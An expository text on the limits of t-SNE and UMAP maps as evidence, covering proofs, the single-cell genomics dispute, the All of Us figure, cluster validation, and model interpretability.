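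Current programs usually start from an informative arrangement of the points. In de Bodt and colleagues' comparison, t-SNE started from the first two principal components and UMAP from coordinates similar to those of Laplacian eigenmaps. Starting this way makes the results more repeatable and gives the clusters a sensible initial layout, but de Bodt and colleagues still warn against reading anything into the distances between clusters.

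Changing the perplexity in t-SNE, or the number of neighbours in UMAP, changes the affinities. De Bodt and colleagues compare adjusting this setting to focusing a microscope, since different values can bring out different aspects of the data. They recommend trying several values but leaving technical settings, such as those for the optimisation, at their defaults. With $n$ data points, a perplexity of $n-1$ or more gives every pair the same affinity, so the map contains no information about the data.

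### Clusters that t-SNE is guaranteed to show

In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that if the data have well-separated clusters, the early exaggeration phase pulls the dots of each cluster together exponentially fast until they form a small clump. The better separated the data, the smaller the clump. They gave only an informal argument that different clumps stay apart, so their proof didn't rule out two clusters shrinking onto the same spot.

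Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, supplied the missing step by following the centre of each clump and showing that the centres keep their distance. They count a cluster as fully visible if any two of its dots are at most half as far apart as either is from any dot outside the cluster. Their theorem applies when no cluster is much smaller than average and each has a typical squared distance $b$ such that, for some number $\gamma$,

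- no two points in the cluster have a squared distance below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each point is within a squared distance of $b$ of at least 51% of its cluster, and
- points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least $1+\gamma\log n$ times the larger of the two values of $b$.

If these conditions hold and the dataset is large enough, t-SNE with early exaggeration makes every cluster visible with high probability. When distances within clusters are nearly equal, both $\gamma$ and the gap between clusters can be small. For $\gamma=0.01$ and 10,000 points, squared distances between clusters need to be only about 9% larger than those within them.

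High dimension helps here because distances concentrate around their average. For bell-shaped clusters in $d$ dimensions, Arora and colleagues require the centres to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, although a typical point is $\sqrt d$ from its own centre. Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. Squared distances within a cluster average 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 283. If two centres are 40 units apart, squared distances between the clusters average 21,600, which is nearly six standard deviations higher. The clusters are therefore easy to separate by distance, even though each has a radius of about 100. A random flat projection would separate them only if their centres were about 100 units apart.

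These theorems describe the map only at the end of early exaggeration, before the program has finished. They also assume an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points, whereas programs use 12 for datasets of any size. Real data often don't meet the theorems' conditions. Yang and colleagues found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show at any perplexity they tried, and those datasets did not meet Arora and colleagues' conditions.

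The guarantee also ensures only that clusters in the data appear as clusters on the map. A person reading the map needs to know whether the clusters they see exist in the data, which the guarantee doesn't establish.

### Distances that t-SNE cannot tell apart

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that they do not imply clusters of any particular strength. Their main results follow from a short calculation. If someone adds a constant $C$ to every squared distance in the data, the affinities become

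$$\frac{e^{-(\|x_i-x_j\|^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-(\|x_i-x_k\|^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}
=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}=p_{j|i}$$

The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears in every term and cancels. The two datasets therefore have the same affinities at any given bandwidth, so the program also sets the same bandwidths for both. Everything after this step depends only on the affinities, so the possible t-SNE maps are the same for both datasets.

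For example, the point with neighbours at distances of 1 and 2 has squared distances of 1 and 4, and adding 100 makes them 101 and 104. The distances are now 10.05 and 10.20, so the second neighbour is only 1.5% further away than the first, instead of twice as far. With a bandwidth of 1, the nearer neighbour still has about 4.5 times the affinity of the other.

We can construct such data by giving each point a new axis of its own and moving it $\sqrt{50}$ along that axis. Any two points then differ by $\sqrt{50}$ on two new axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

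Rescaling the data doesn't change the t-SNE map either, because the bandwidths change in proportion. Bergam and colleagues combined the two operations to build an "impostor" of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells with 50 coordinates each. They shrank all the squared distances, added 1 to each, and used multidimensional scaling to find points with the resulting distances. The t-SNE map of the impostor looked like the map of the real cells, with the same distinct clusters, but in the impostor itself, points in different clusters were barely further apart than points in the same cluster.

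They proved that every dataset has such impostors, with silhouette scores arbitrarily close to zero. Even a map with two perfect clusters and the maximum silhouette score of 1 can come from data with almost no separation. The impostor keeps the distances in the same order, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours as in the original data. The map therefore shows correctly which cells are most alike, but not whether they are much more alike than the others or only very slightly.

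Ignoring a constant can also help, because it removes much of the effect of random noise. In the earlier example of two kinds of item in 300 dimensions, noise adds about 600 to every squared distance, so the squared distances are about 600 within a kind and 1,000 between kinds. t-SNE treats these the same as 0 and 400, roughly what they would be without the noise. Bergam and colleagues saw this with samples from two bell-shaped clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more alike as the dimension rose, but the map hardly changed.

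So whether the map exaggerates the clusters depends on what the constant represents. If it is measurement noise, t-SNE has usefully removed it. If it reflects real differences between individual cells, the map hides how varied each cluster is. The map looks the same in both cases, so the user has to find out which case applies from the original data or from knowing how the measurements were made.

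The exact cancellation no longer holds if analysts first reduce their data with principal component analysis, as many do. In tests with 1,000 points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar maps from datasets with very different degrees of separation. The exact cancellation doesn't hold for UMAP either. Its map of the impostor showed the same clusters as its map of the real cells, but in different positions.

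**Nearly identical data can also give completely different maps.** Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all 1 unit apart and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE and UMAP each drew strikingly different maps. For t-SNE, they proved that any balanced map of any dataset is also a balanced map of some dataset whose points are almost equally far apart. Such a dataset can be made by shrinking the original squared distances until they are nearly equal, then adding the same constant to each.

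They chose these changes deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often small measurement errors would have the same effect. But much high-dimensional data consists of points at similar distances from one another, so they argue that the instability matters in practice.

### Extra points and outliers

Adding a single point can ruin a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE drew them as two clear clumps. Then they added one point at the average position of all the others, and the clumps disappeared. Principal component analysis showed the two clusters equally well before and after.

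The added point is an extreme hub because it lies at the centre of the data. Unless the clusters are very far apart, it is closer to nearly every other point than those points are to one another. It therefore receives a large share of each point's affinity, leaving less for the true members of that point's cluster.

Lower perplexity makes the effect stronger, because each point has fewer effective neighbours. At a perplexity of 1, the added point takes all the affinity. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE then can't distinguish a dataset with a silhouette score of about 0.42 from one in which all points are equally far apart. Adding one point also ruined the map of a 5,000-point dataset. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several could considerably change the shapes of its clusters.

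Real data were more robust. Bergam and colleagues had to add 220 points to a set of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics to halve the silhouette score of its t-SNE map. They made each point by averaging a central position with ten random articles, which placed it between topics.

Conversely, t-SNE makes distant outliers look ordinary. However remote a point is, its affinities for the others add up to 1, so its values of $p_{ij}$ total at least $1/(2n)$. On the map, a dot far from all the others would have almost no affinity with them, so attraction would exceed repulsion and pull the dot inwards. Bergam and colleagues proved that, in any balanced map of a large dataset, the gap between one dot and the rest is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest are less than one unit across). In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width.

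In a test on 5,050 records from a financial dataset, 50 of which were fraudulent and lay far from the others, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while principal component analysis kept most of them separate. UMAP has the same weakness and tends to place outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often leaves them at the edge. Neither kind of map is therefore reliable for finding unusual cases.

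### The map with the best score

Li and Mossel asked what t-SNE would draw if it always found the map with the lowest possible divergence. If the data points are all equally far apart, it would place every dot on the same spot. Every pair of points has the same affinity in the data, and this placement gives every pair the same affinity on the map, so the divergence is zero. With more than three points, no other flat map achieves this.

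Li and Mossel extended this result to random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are only approximately equally far apart. They assumed that all points have the same fixed bandwidth, which makes the affinities between points nearly equal. Putting all the dots in one place then gives a divergence close to zero. The best map's divergence must be at least as low, so its affinities must also be nearly equal, which is possible only if most of the dots are very close together. All but a fraction $r$ of the dots lie within a ball of radius $r$, where $r$ shrinks as the dimension $d$ grows, and the remaining dots are not far outside the ball.

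This collapse is slow, because the theorem requires the radius $r$ to shrink more slowly than $d^{-1/6}$, which is 0.33 for 768 dimensions and 0.1 for a million. The radius is measured in the map's units, where affinity falls to half its maximum at a distance of 1. Plotting software normally enlarges a map to fill the page, so a viewer wouldn't notice that the dots had collapsed.

The collapse leaves open why t-SNE maps so often look useful. Arora and colleagues' results imply that t-SNE should separate the two caps of Li and Mossel's divided sphere. Li and Mossel suggest several ways to reconcile this with the collapse. All the dots may lie very close together but form two clusters when enlarged. The clusters may be clear at the end of early exaggeration, the last stage Arora and colleagues' theorem covers, and deteriorate afterwards. Or the program may settle into a balanced arrangement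 that looks better than the one with the best score.

The experiments mainly support the view that both results hold, but at different scales. With 1,000 points in 20 dimensions, t-SNE drew the two caps as separate clusters but showed no recognisable structure inside either. The map shrank rapidly during early exaggeration and then expanded again. The clusters were tighter at the end of early exaggeration than in the final map, so the clustering may also deteriorate somewhat.

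The bandwidths are another reason why ordinary maps don't collapse. Li and Mossel ran their experiments at a perplexity of 30, which makes each point concentrate its affinity on about 30 others. When all distances are similar, the program has to choose very narrow bandwidths to do this. Small differences in distance, which mean very little for random points, then become large differences in affinity. As a result, the final map had not collapsed for points in 20 dimensions, and even for points in 100,000 dimensions it had only shrunk.

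### Six methods on four datasets

De Bodt and colleagues compared t-SNE and UMAP with PCA, MDS, Laplacian eigenmaps and PHATE, which applies MDS to distances based on random walks between neighbouring points. They used standard software and mostly default settings. The table shows neighbour recall for ten neighbours and the correlation between distances in the data and on the map.

| Dataset | Measure | PCA | MDS | Laplacian eigenmaps | PHATE | t-SNE | UMAP |
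|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain | Neighbour recall | 2% | 4% | 11% | 19% | **46%** | 25% |
| | Distance correlation | **0.92** | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Brain organoids | Neighbour recall | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% | **38%** | 21% |
| | Distance correlation | 0.88 | **0.89** | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Human genotypes | Neighbour recall | 4% | 4% | 4% | 12% | **20%** | 14% |
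| | Distance correlation | **0.83** | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | Neighbour recall | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | **26%** | 8% |
| | Distance correlation | 0.32 | **0.63** | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

t-SNE kept the most neighbours every time, and UMAP the second most, but even t-SNE lost more than half of them. PCA and MDS preserved distances best but never kept more than 4% of neighbours. UMAP's distance correlation was higher than t-SNE's only for the mouse cells, although its larger clumps might suggest that it represents the overall layout better.

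The result for distances depends on the measure. De Bodt and colleagues also calculated how much the ratio between map distance and original distance varies from pair to pair. By this measure, MDS was best and t-SNE second on all four datasets, ahead of PCA. A likely reason is that PCA puts some distant points almost on top of each other, as it did with patients E and F in the earlier example. This gives those pairs a ratio near zero but has little effect on a correlation that mostly reflects large distances.

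t-SNE and UMAP can reveal small groups but obscure how those groups relate. For the mouse cells, both methods separated about a dozen families of cells but didn't group them into the three major classes visible on the PCA and MDS maps. For the organoids, both broke a continuous development into separate clusters. On the genotype maps, t-SNE found groups as small as a single family. But a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two, which makes populations look more separate than they are.

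Coda and colleagues measured directly how well each map preserved the layout of clusters. They ranked the distances between known cell types in the mouse data and compared that ranking with the one on the map. The rank correlation was 0.94 for PCA, 0.59 for t-SNE and 0.43 for UMAP. They also calculated neighbour recall on a sample of 5,000 cells, using 30 neighbours instead of ten, and found 60% for t-SNE and 58% for UMAP. UMAP's lower recall thus seems to come mainly from the very closest neighbours.

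They propose doing explicitly what t-SNE does implicitly. Their method divides the data into clusters with a separate program, maps each cluster, and then arranges these maps on the page without changing their shapes. The user can widen the gaps by a chosen factor to prevent overlap. For the mouse cells, one version kept 56% of neighbours and had a rank correlation of 0.86 for the layout of clusters, so it lost a few neighbours but arranged the clusters much more accurately. This required multiplying the distances between clusters by 4.27, so the gaps on its map are also much too wide, but the user knows by how much.

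## What a two-dimensional map is evidence for

Researchers use two-dimensional maps to find hypotheses, to communicate established results, and to support conclusions. De Bodt and colleagues defend using maps to find hypotheses, and also to communicate results, because a printed map lets readers examine data they would rarely download. But they want researchers to use other methods to test whatever a map suggests before drawing conclusions.

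A map supports a claim only if it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. White space between two clumps in a t-SNE map is therefore poor evidence of a wide gap in the data. Bergam and colleagues showed that data with almost no separation can produce the same map as data with a wide gap. UMAP can even divide a single group, as Irizarry (2024) showed in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* with 100 random points drawn from one bell-shaped cloud in three variables.

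Colours can be better evidence than gaps. t-SNE and UMAP normally place the dots without using any labels. If someone then colours each cell's dot by the drug the cell received, and the colours occupy different regions of the map, the data must contain some information associated with the drug. Otherwise the colours would be mixed at random. The map is then evidence that the groups differ somehow, but it doesn't establish how much or why. Mixed colours don't establish that the groups are alike, since the map may have lost the difference.

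Comparing a map with labels is a useful check only if the labels were produced independently of the map. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, point out that common software for analysing cells finds each cell's nearest neighbours once, then uses that list both to divide the cells into clusters and to draw the map. The clusters will tend to look tidy on the map whether or not they are real, so the agreement confirms very little.

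### The dispute over maps of single cells

Single-cell experiments measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many thousands of cells, and papers usually present the results as a t-SNE or UMAP map. Chari and Pachter criticised this practice, which is one of the most common uses of two-dimensional maps in science. In several collections of mouse cells, they compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the gene data. The average Jaccard distance, which is the share of cells on at least one list that are not on both, was more than 0.7. Two lists of 30 that share 14 cells have a Jaccard distance of about 0.7, so average neighbour recall was below about 46%.

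The maps preserved the larger layout no better. Rankings of the cell types by their distance from one another on the maps had a correlation of 0.4 or less with the same rankings in the gene data. One dataset also contained over 2.5 million small groups in which the cells were all equally far from one another, with short distances in some groups and long distances in others. The UMAP map scattered the closely spaced and widely spaced groups in the same way.

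Errors like these can lead to wrong decisions. Researchers often merge cells from two experiments and look at a map to judge whether the merging program has mixed them properly. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells with two different programs. The mixing was similar in the merged gene data, but UMAP showed the cells well mixed for one program and unmixed for the other. Anyone who used those maps to choose a program would have been relying on an artefact. In another dataset, changing the number of neighbours made whole populations of cells seem present under one condition and missing under another.

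In their best-known example, they trained a neural network called Picasso to arrange cells in any chosen outline while keeping the distances between them as accurate as it could. An elephant-shaped map made this way preserved the distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and preserved the spread within each type better. They argued that if an elephant fits the data as well as a t-SNE map does, the shapes on the t-SNE map are arbitrary.

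Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but objected that both measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They added measures of how well each map preserves neighbours and cell types. Predicting a cell's type from its nearest dots worked more than 90% of the time on the t-SNE and UMAP maps, but less than 62% on the elephant and on a map of the first two principal components. Neighbour recall was above 15% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 5% for the other two.

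Every map had a recall under 40%, but a map with recall that low can still be 90% accurate on cell types. Most of the dots around a cell are the right type, even though they aren't its true neighbours. The Wikipedia maps similarly showed the right topics but the wrong neighbours.

Researchers had defined the cell types by clustering the same gene data, which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated a dataset whose true classes they knew, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated them. This refutes the elephant argument, because a map that mixes the cell types together is worse than one that separates them. But Lause and colleagues did not address the merging example or the vanishing populations in their reply.

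Lause and colleagues found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the gene data. They take this as a sign that distance concentration has made the original distances hardly worth preserving. But the scores would also be higher if the maps exaggerated the separation between cell types, and we can't determine from the scores alone which explanation is right.

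The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Lause and colleagues accept that flat maps distort distances, advise against using map coordinates in further calculations, and want every insight validated in the original data. Chari and Pachter accept that maps can reflect the broad structure of a dataset, and would tolerate them as "cartoon diagrams" drawn after the analysis is finished. They disagree about using maps to explore data, which Lause and colleagues recommend. Chari and Pachter think maps do more harm than good in exploration, because users can't tell which features to ignore and end up investigating the method and the data at the same time.

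This disagreement is mostly about how much work it takes to rule out false leads. A map that suggests five wrong hypotheses and one right one is worth having if each takes ten minutes to check in the original data, but not if each takes a year in a laboratory. Neither paper reports how many hypotheses drawn from maps survive testing, which would do more to settle the disagreement than another measure of distortion.

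Chari and Pachter suggest other displays for particular questions, such as tree diagrams for the relationships between clusters, and heatmaps that show which genes distinguish them. They would find the clusters themselves in more than two dimensions. De Bodt and colleagues reply that clustering also depends on subjective choices and arguably distorts data more than a map does. A map gives each cell two coordinates, whereas a cluster label gives it none, so all the cells in a cluster become identical and any gradual change between clusters becomes a sharp border. Many clustering programs will also divide a single bell-shaped cloud into five clusters if the user asks for five. De Bodt and colleagues think clustering attracts less criticism because a list of labels doesn't make the same immediate impression as a picture. (Dmitry Kobak is an author of both their review and the reply to Chari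 and Pachter, so the two are not independent voices.)

The comparison is fair, but the maps still have flaws. If the clusters were computed from the same nearest neighbours as the map, the two share their errors, and a reader who sees both may become more confident without learning anything new.

### The All of Us figure

All of Us is an American research programme that aims to collect health and genetic data from at least a million people. In February 2024 it published 245,388 genomes, and 77% of its participants came from groups historically under-represented in medical research. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (All of Us Research Program Genomics Investigators, 2024) illustrated this diversity with a UMAP map. The investigators first reduced the genomes with principal component analysis, then drew each participant as a dot, coloured by self-described race in one panel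 and by ethnicity in another. The dots formed distinct clumps that largely matched the colours.

Geneticists objected within days. Ewan Birney, deputy director-general of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, thought many people would take such figures as support for the idea that race and ethnicity align closely with genetics (Kozlov, 2024, *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*). He also wrote that the distinctness of the clumps was "an artefact/feature of UMAP" (quoted in *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity*, 2024). The statistical geneticist Roshni Patel said that genetic variation is a continuum and that nobody can objectively divide ancestry into discrete groups (quoted in Nature's summary of Kozlov's article).

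Alexander Bick, who co-wrote the paper, told Kozlov that the figure "fell short of our intended goal" but defended the analysis behind it. In April 2024 Josh Denny, the programme's chief executive, called the figure a mistake and said a revision was under way.

Irizarry tried to reproduce the effect with a similar public dataset. The dataset included Puerto Ricans and African Americans, two groups with both European and West African ancestry, along with British, Spanish and Nigerian people to represent those origins. UMAP drew the two American groups as two clusters, with some members of each group in the other's cluster. On a plot of the first two principal components, the same people were spread between the Europeans and the West Africans, with no clear break.

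That plot is not decisive by itself, because a two-dimensional projection can hide a gap that lies along another component. But it fits the known history of both groups, whose members have inherited European and African ancestry in widely varying proportions. A later analysis of about two million common variants in more than 230,000 unrelated All of Us participants also found gradients within the self-identified groups, according to *Research Supports Moving Away from Reliance on Race as a Risk Factor* (Lin, 2025).

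The colours on the All of Us map are evidence that self-described race carries some information about ancestry, which geneticists already knew, but the white space doesn't show that the groups are discrete. A third panel of the same figure plotted each person's ancestry as a mixture of six components, so the researchers had published the gradual variation alongside the map.

The case also suggests that a map can mislead even when it is used only to communicate a result. The investigators used UMAP to show that their participants were diverse, which they had established in other ways. They weren't using it to test whether races are discrete. But readers also took the picture to mean that the groups are separate, and this stood out more than the diversity. A map is suitable for communicating a result only if whatever stands out most has also been checked.

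### How published research uses maps

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, studied how scientists outside computer science use maps. They counted 21,249 papers that cited a dimensionality reduction method, then closely read a separate sample of 71 from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common way of reading a map was to compare its clusters with one another, which 46 of the 71 papers did. Thirty-four gave meaning to the axes or to whole regions. Only eight compared individual points, the use for which t-SNE's preservation of neighbours would matter most.

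The figure of 46 is not a count of mistakes, because comparing clusters can mean simply describing how they differ, and many of the papers used principal component analysis, which gives meaningful distances. But Cashman and colleagues found that misinterpretation was common, particularly in how people read the finished picture. They also found that researchers often checked that a map showed groups they already knew about, took this as proof that the map was sound, and then looked for new groups on the same map. A map can show the known groups correctly and still show new groups that aren't real, because well-separated groups are the easiest to show correctly.

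In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2026), Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers about tools for exploring data visually. t-SNE appeared in 75 and UMAP in 31. They sorted the papers by what people were meant to do with the maps, and judged which methods suited each task. When the task was to find neighbours or clusters, the papers mostly used a suitable method. Suitable methods were much less common when the task was to compare the distances between clusters or their densities, because many papers used t-SNE or UMAP for that too. The same was true of papers published after well-known guides had warned against this use.

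About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Three said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticize a less familiar method. Five had trouble deciding which version of a map to publish because the map changed so much with the settings. The interviews suggest that more warnings in academic papers won't help much as long as the popular method is also the one reviewers accept.

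They counted mismatches between methods and tasks, not wrong conclusions, and the count depends on their judgement of which methods suit which tasks. For example, they class t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding outliers because people in an earlier experiment found outliers most easily on such maps. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE pulls remote points in towards the rest, so some of the uses counted as correct may be unsafe. Principal component analysis and multidimensional scaling were mismatched with their tasks about half the time, so the problem isn't limited to t-SNE and UMAP.

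### Checking a suspected cluster

Suppose a map of 10,000 cells shows an island of 200 dots beside a clump of 800, and a biologist suspects the island is a new cell type.

The biologist can begin by calculating neighbour recall for the island alone, because the average for the whole map may hide a much worse region. Low recall does not by itself discredit the island, since the missing neighbours may be elsewhere on it. The biologist can also calculate what share of each cell's ten nearest neighbours in the data are anywhere on the island. This share would average about 2% if the 200 cells had nothing in common. Van der Hoorn and colleagues use a similar share, weighted by the strength of each link, and call it precision. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a program, scDEED, that checks for untrustworthy dots automatically.

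A high share of neighbours inside a group shows that its cells belong together, but not that they are separate from the rest. If cells are spaced evenly along a line, each cell's ten nearest neighbours are the five on either side. In a stretch of 200 cells from the middle of the line, only the five cells at each end have neighbours outside the stretch. Counting ten neighbours for each cell gives 2,000, of which 30 are outside. The share inside is therefore 98.5%, even though the stretch is an arbitrary piece of a continuum.

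The next step is to redraw the map with different random seeds, which change the program's random choices, and with different values for the perplexity or the number of neighbours. If the 200 cells scatter whenever a setting changes, the island was probably an accident of one run. If they stay together, many people would consider the question settled.

Getting the same map on every run doesn't show that its patterns are real, because a map can reproduce noise very consistently. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP repeatedly on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. On some, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. But when the data were a single bell-shaped cloud in three dimensions, the median of 1,000 maps was almost identical to any one of them, and all of them showed meaningless dense and sparse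 patches.

Rerunning the program with a new seed changes its random choices but not the sample, so points that are crowded together by chance form the same patches in every run. When Irizarry repeated the experiment with one bell-shaped cloud, the maps differed each time, but Irizarry had drawn 100 new points for each map.

Nylund and colleagues therefore recommend changing the data slightly before each run, by adding a little noise or leaving out some points, and then taking each dot's median position across the runs. Adding 1% or 5% noise made the false patches fade without greatly affecting the maps' quality scores. With more noise, the maps preserved neighbours less well, though they often represented the overall layout better. An island that remains after this process doesn't depend on a few accidentally crowded cells, but it might still be part of a continuum.

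To rule that out, the biologist has to look for a gap in the original data. The obvious test, whether the island's cells differ on average from their neighbours in the clump, is misleading because the map put them on the island for being different, so the averages will differ with or without a gap. If you split 200 values from a single bell curve at the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. That is roughly 19 times the standard error, which would count as overwhelming evidence of two groups on any standard test.

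A better test is whether few cells lie between the island and the clump. The biologist can draw a line through the original space from the centre of one to the centre of the other, and record how far along it each cell lies. A histogram of these positions has two humps if there is a gap between the groups, and one if the cells form a continuum.

With thousands of variables, even this can go wrong. Suppose someone randomly picks one group of 200 cells and another of 800 from a single cloud with 2,000 independent variables, each with a standard deviation of 1. Chance alone puts the two groups' centres about $\sqrt{2000\,(1/200+1/800)}\approx3.5$ apart. Along the line between the centres, the groups therefore appear as two humps 3.5 standard deviations apart, although all the cells came from the same cloud. This happens because the line is fitted to chance differences between these particular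 cells. The remedy is to draw both the map and the line using half of the cells, then measure where the other half fall along the line. A real gap remains in the second half, unlike one produced by chance.

A gap that passes this test is really in the data, but it may not be biological. If a laboratory processed some of the cells on a different day, small differences in the procedure can make them a distinct cluster that passes every check so far. Only new data can reveal this. The biologist should write down which genes distinguish the island and roughly what share of cells it should contain, then look for such cells in other animals that another laboratory has processed. The biologist could also check the island against a measurement that wasn't used to make the map. In one of the datasets that Chari and Pachter used, for instance, the record of which drugs each cell had received came from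 separate molecular tags, not from the activity of its genes. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) likewise recommends that researchers validate by experiment anything they notice on a UMAP map.

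## Whether the most accurate models must be the least transparent

A biologist who wants to know what distinguishes a group of cells can train a model to recognise the group and then read the model, if it is readable, instead of starting from a map. On tables of named measurements, such as medical records, a readable model often comes within a percentage point or two of the best opaque model's accuracy. Many researchers have argued that the most accurate models are the ones nobody can read, which is mostly wrong for such tables but right for images and language.

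### Three meanings of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things that people mean when they call a model transparent:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take in the whole model and work through a prediction by hand in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** every input, number and calculation in the model has a meaning that a person can grasp.
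- **Algorithmic transparency:** a person can understand how training works and prove, for example, that it always arrives at a single best solution.

A model can have some of these properties without the others. A linear model might predict a disease by multiplying the activity of each of 10,000 genes by a weight and adding up the results to get a score. With a standard penalty on large weights, training provably ends at a single best set of weights, so the model has algorithmic transparency. It is also decomposable, because each weight gives the change in the score when one gene's activity rises by one unit. But it isn't simulatable, because a person who took five seconds per multiplication would need almost 14 hours to work out a single prediction.

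| Model | Run by hand | Read each part | Understand the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5 named variables | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear, 10,000 named variables | no | yes | yes |
| Linear, 768 coordinates of an embedding vector | no | no | yes |
| Large neural network | no | no | no |

Simulatability can mean that a person can work through a single prediction, or that they can understand the whole model. A decision tree that asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions in sequence can have more than a million end points, so nobody could read the whole tree, even though anyone can follow one patient through it in 20 steps. Lipton concludes that no type of model is transparent by nature, and that a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules.

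Decomposability can give false confidence, because the meaning of a weight depends on which other variables are in the model. Lipton gives the example of flu and vaccination. Suppose that 80% of 1,000 old people and 20% of 1,000 young people get vaccinated, and that vaccination halves the risk of flu, from 20% to 10% for the old and from 2% to 1% for the young. Then 8.2% of vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 5.6% of the unvaccinated, because most vaccinated people are old. A model without age would give vaccination a weight that raises the predicted risk, and adding age would reverse the sign of that weight.

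### The argument for a trade-off

The argument that accurate models must be opaque has two premises. The first is that accuracy requires flexibility, because the world is complicated and a model limited to a few simple shapes will fit it badly. The second is that flexibility makes a model unreadable. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) lists reasons for this: flexible models tend to have more parts, represent things in ways that have no names, and let variables interact.

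In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman made a well-known argument that accuracy conflicts with simplicity, a conflict he called the Occam dilemma. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", he wrote. Breiman had helped to invent a standard method for building decision trees, and he gave such trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Random forests, which he also invented, combine the answers of many trees and predict better, but he accepted that no doctor could interpret fifty trees hooked together.

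Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, replied that the dilemma was avoidable. On one of the company's datasets, a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman regarded this as an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recounts the exchange and argues that Hoadley's result was the norm. According to Rudin, Breiman compared complex models with only two kinds of simple model, linear models and trees built by a quick procedure that doesn't search for the best tree. Computers could hardly have done better when Breiman's tree-building method appeared in 1984.

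In 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI. The announcement illustrated the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability with a chart on which accuracy fell smoothly as models became easier to explain. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, pointed out that the chart wasn't based on data and that its axes had no units (Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). The chart is therefore not evidence that the trade-off exists.

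Crook and colleagues defend a weaker claim than Breiman's, that for some real-world tasks, better performance necessarily makes a model harder to explain. Examples like Hoadley's weaken Breiman's claim about what is "generally" true, but they can't refute a claim about only some tasks.

### A readable model of pneumonia risk

The premise that flexibility makes a model unreadable fails for additive models. These replace each weight of a linear model with a curve:

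$$\text{score}=b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

Each curve can have any shape. For example, the risk that a released prisoner will reoffend falls with age and then levels off, which a single weight can't represent. Some additive models also include terms for selected pairs of variables. A person can plot every curve and every pair, so the model is decomposable even when it is too long to run by hand. Reading it also stays within the limits Halford and colleagues measured, because no part requires considering more than two variables jointly.

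Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained such a model on the records of pneumonia patients, to help a hospital decide whom to admit and whom to treat at home. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) reports that it predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.857. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Alongside their claim of a trade-off, Holzinger and colleagues cited this model as about as accurate as the best opaque ones.

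The model also associated asthma with a lower risk of death. In the records, fewer patients with asthma had died, because they had received more aggressive treatment. But if the hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that had kept such patients alive. Because the model was readable, Caruana and colleagues could find the asthma term and remove it.

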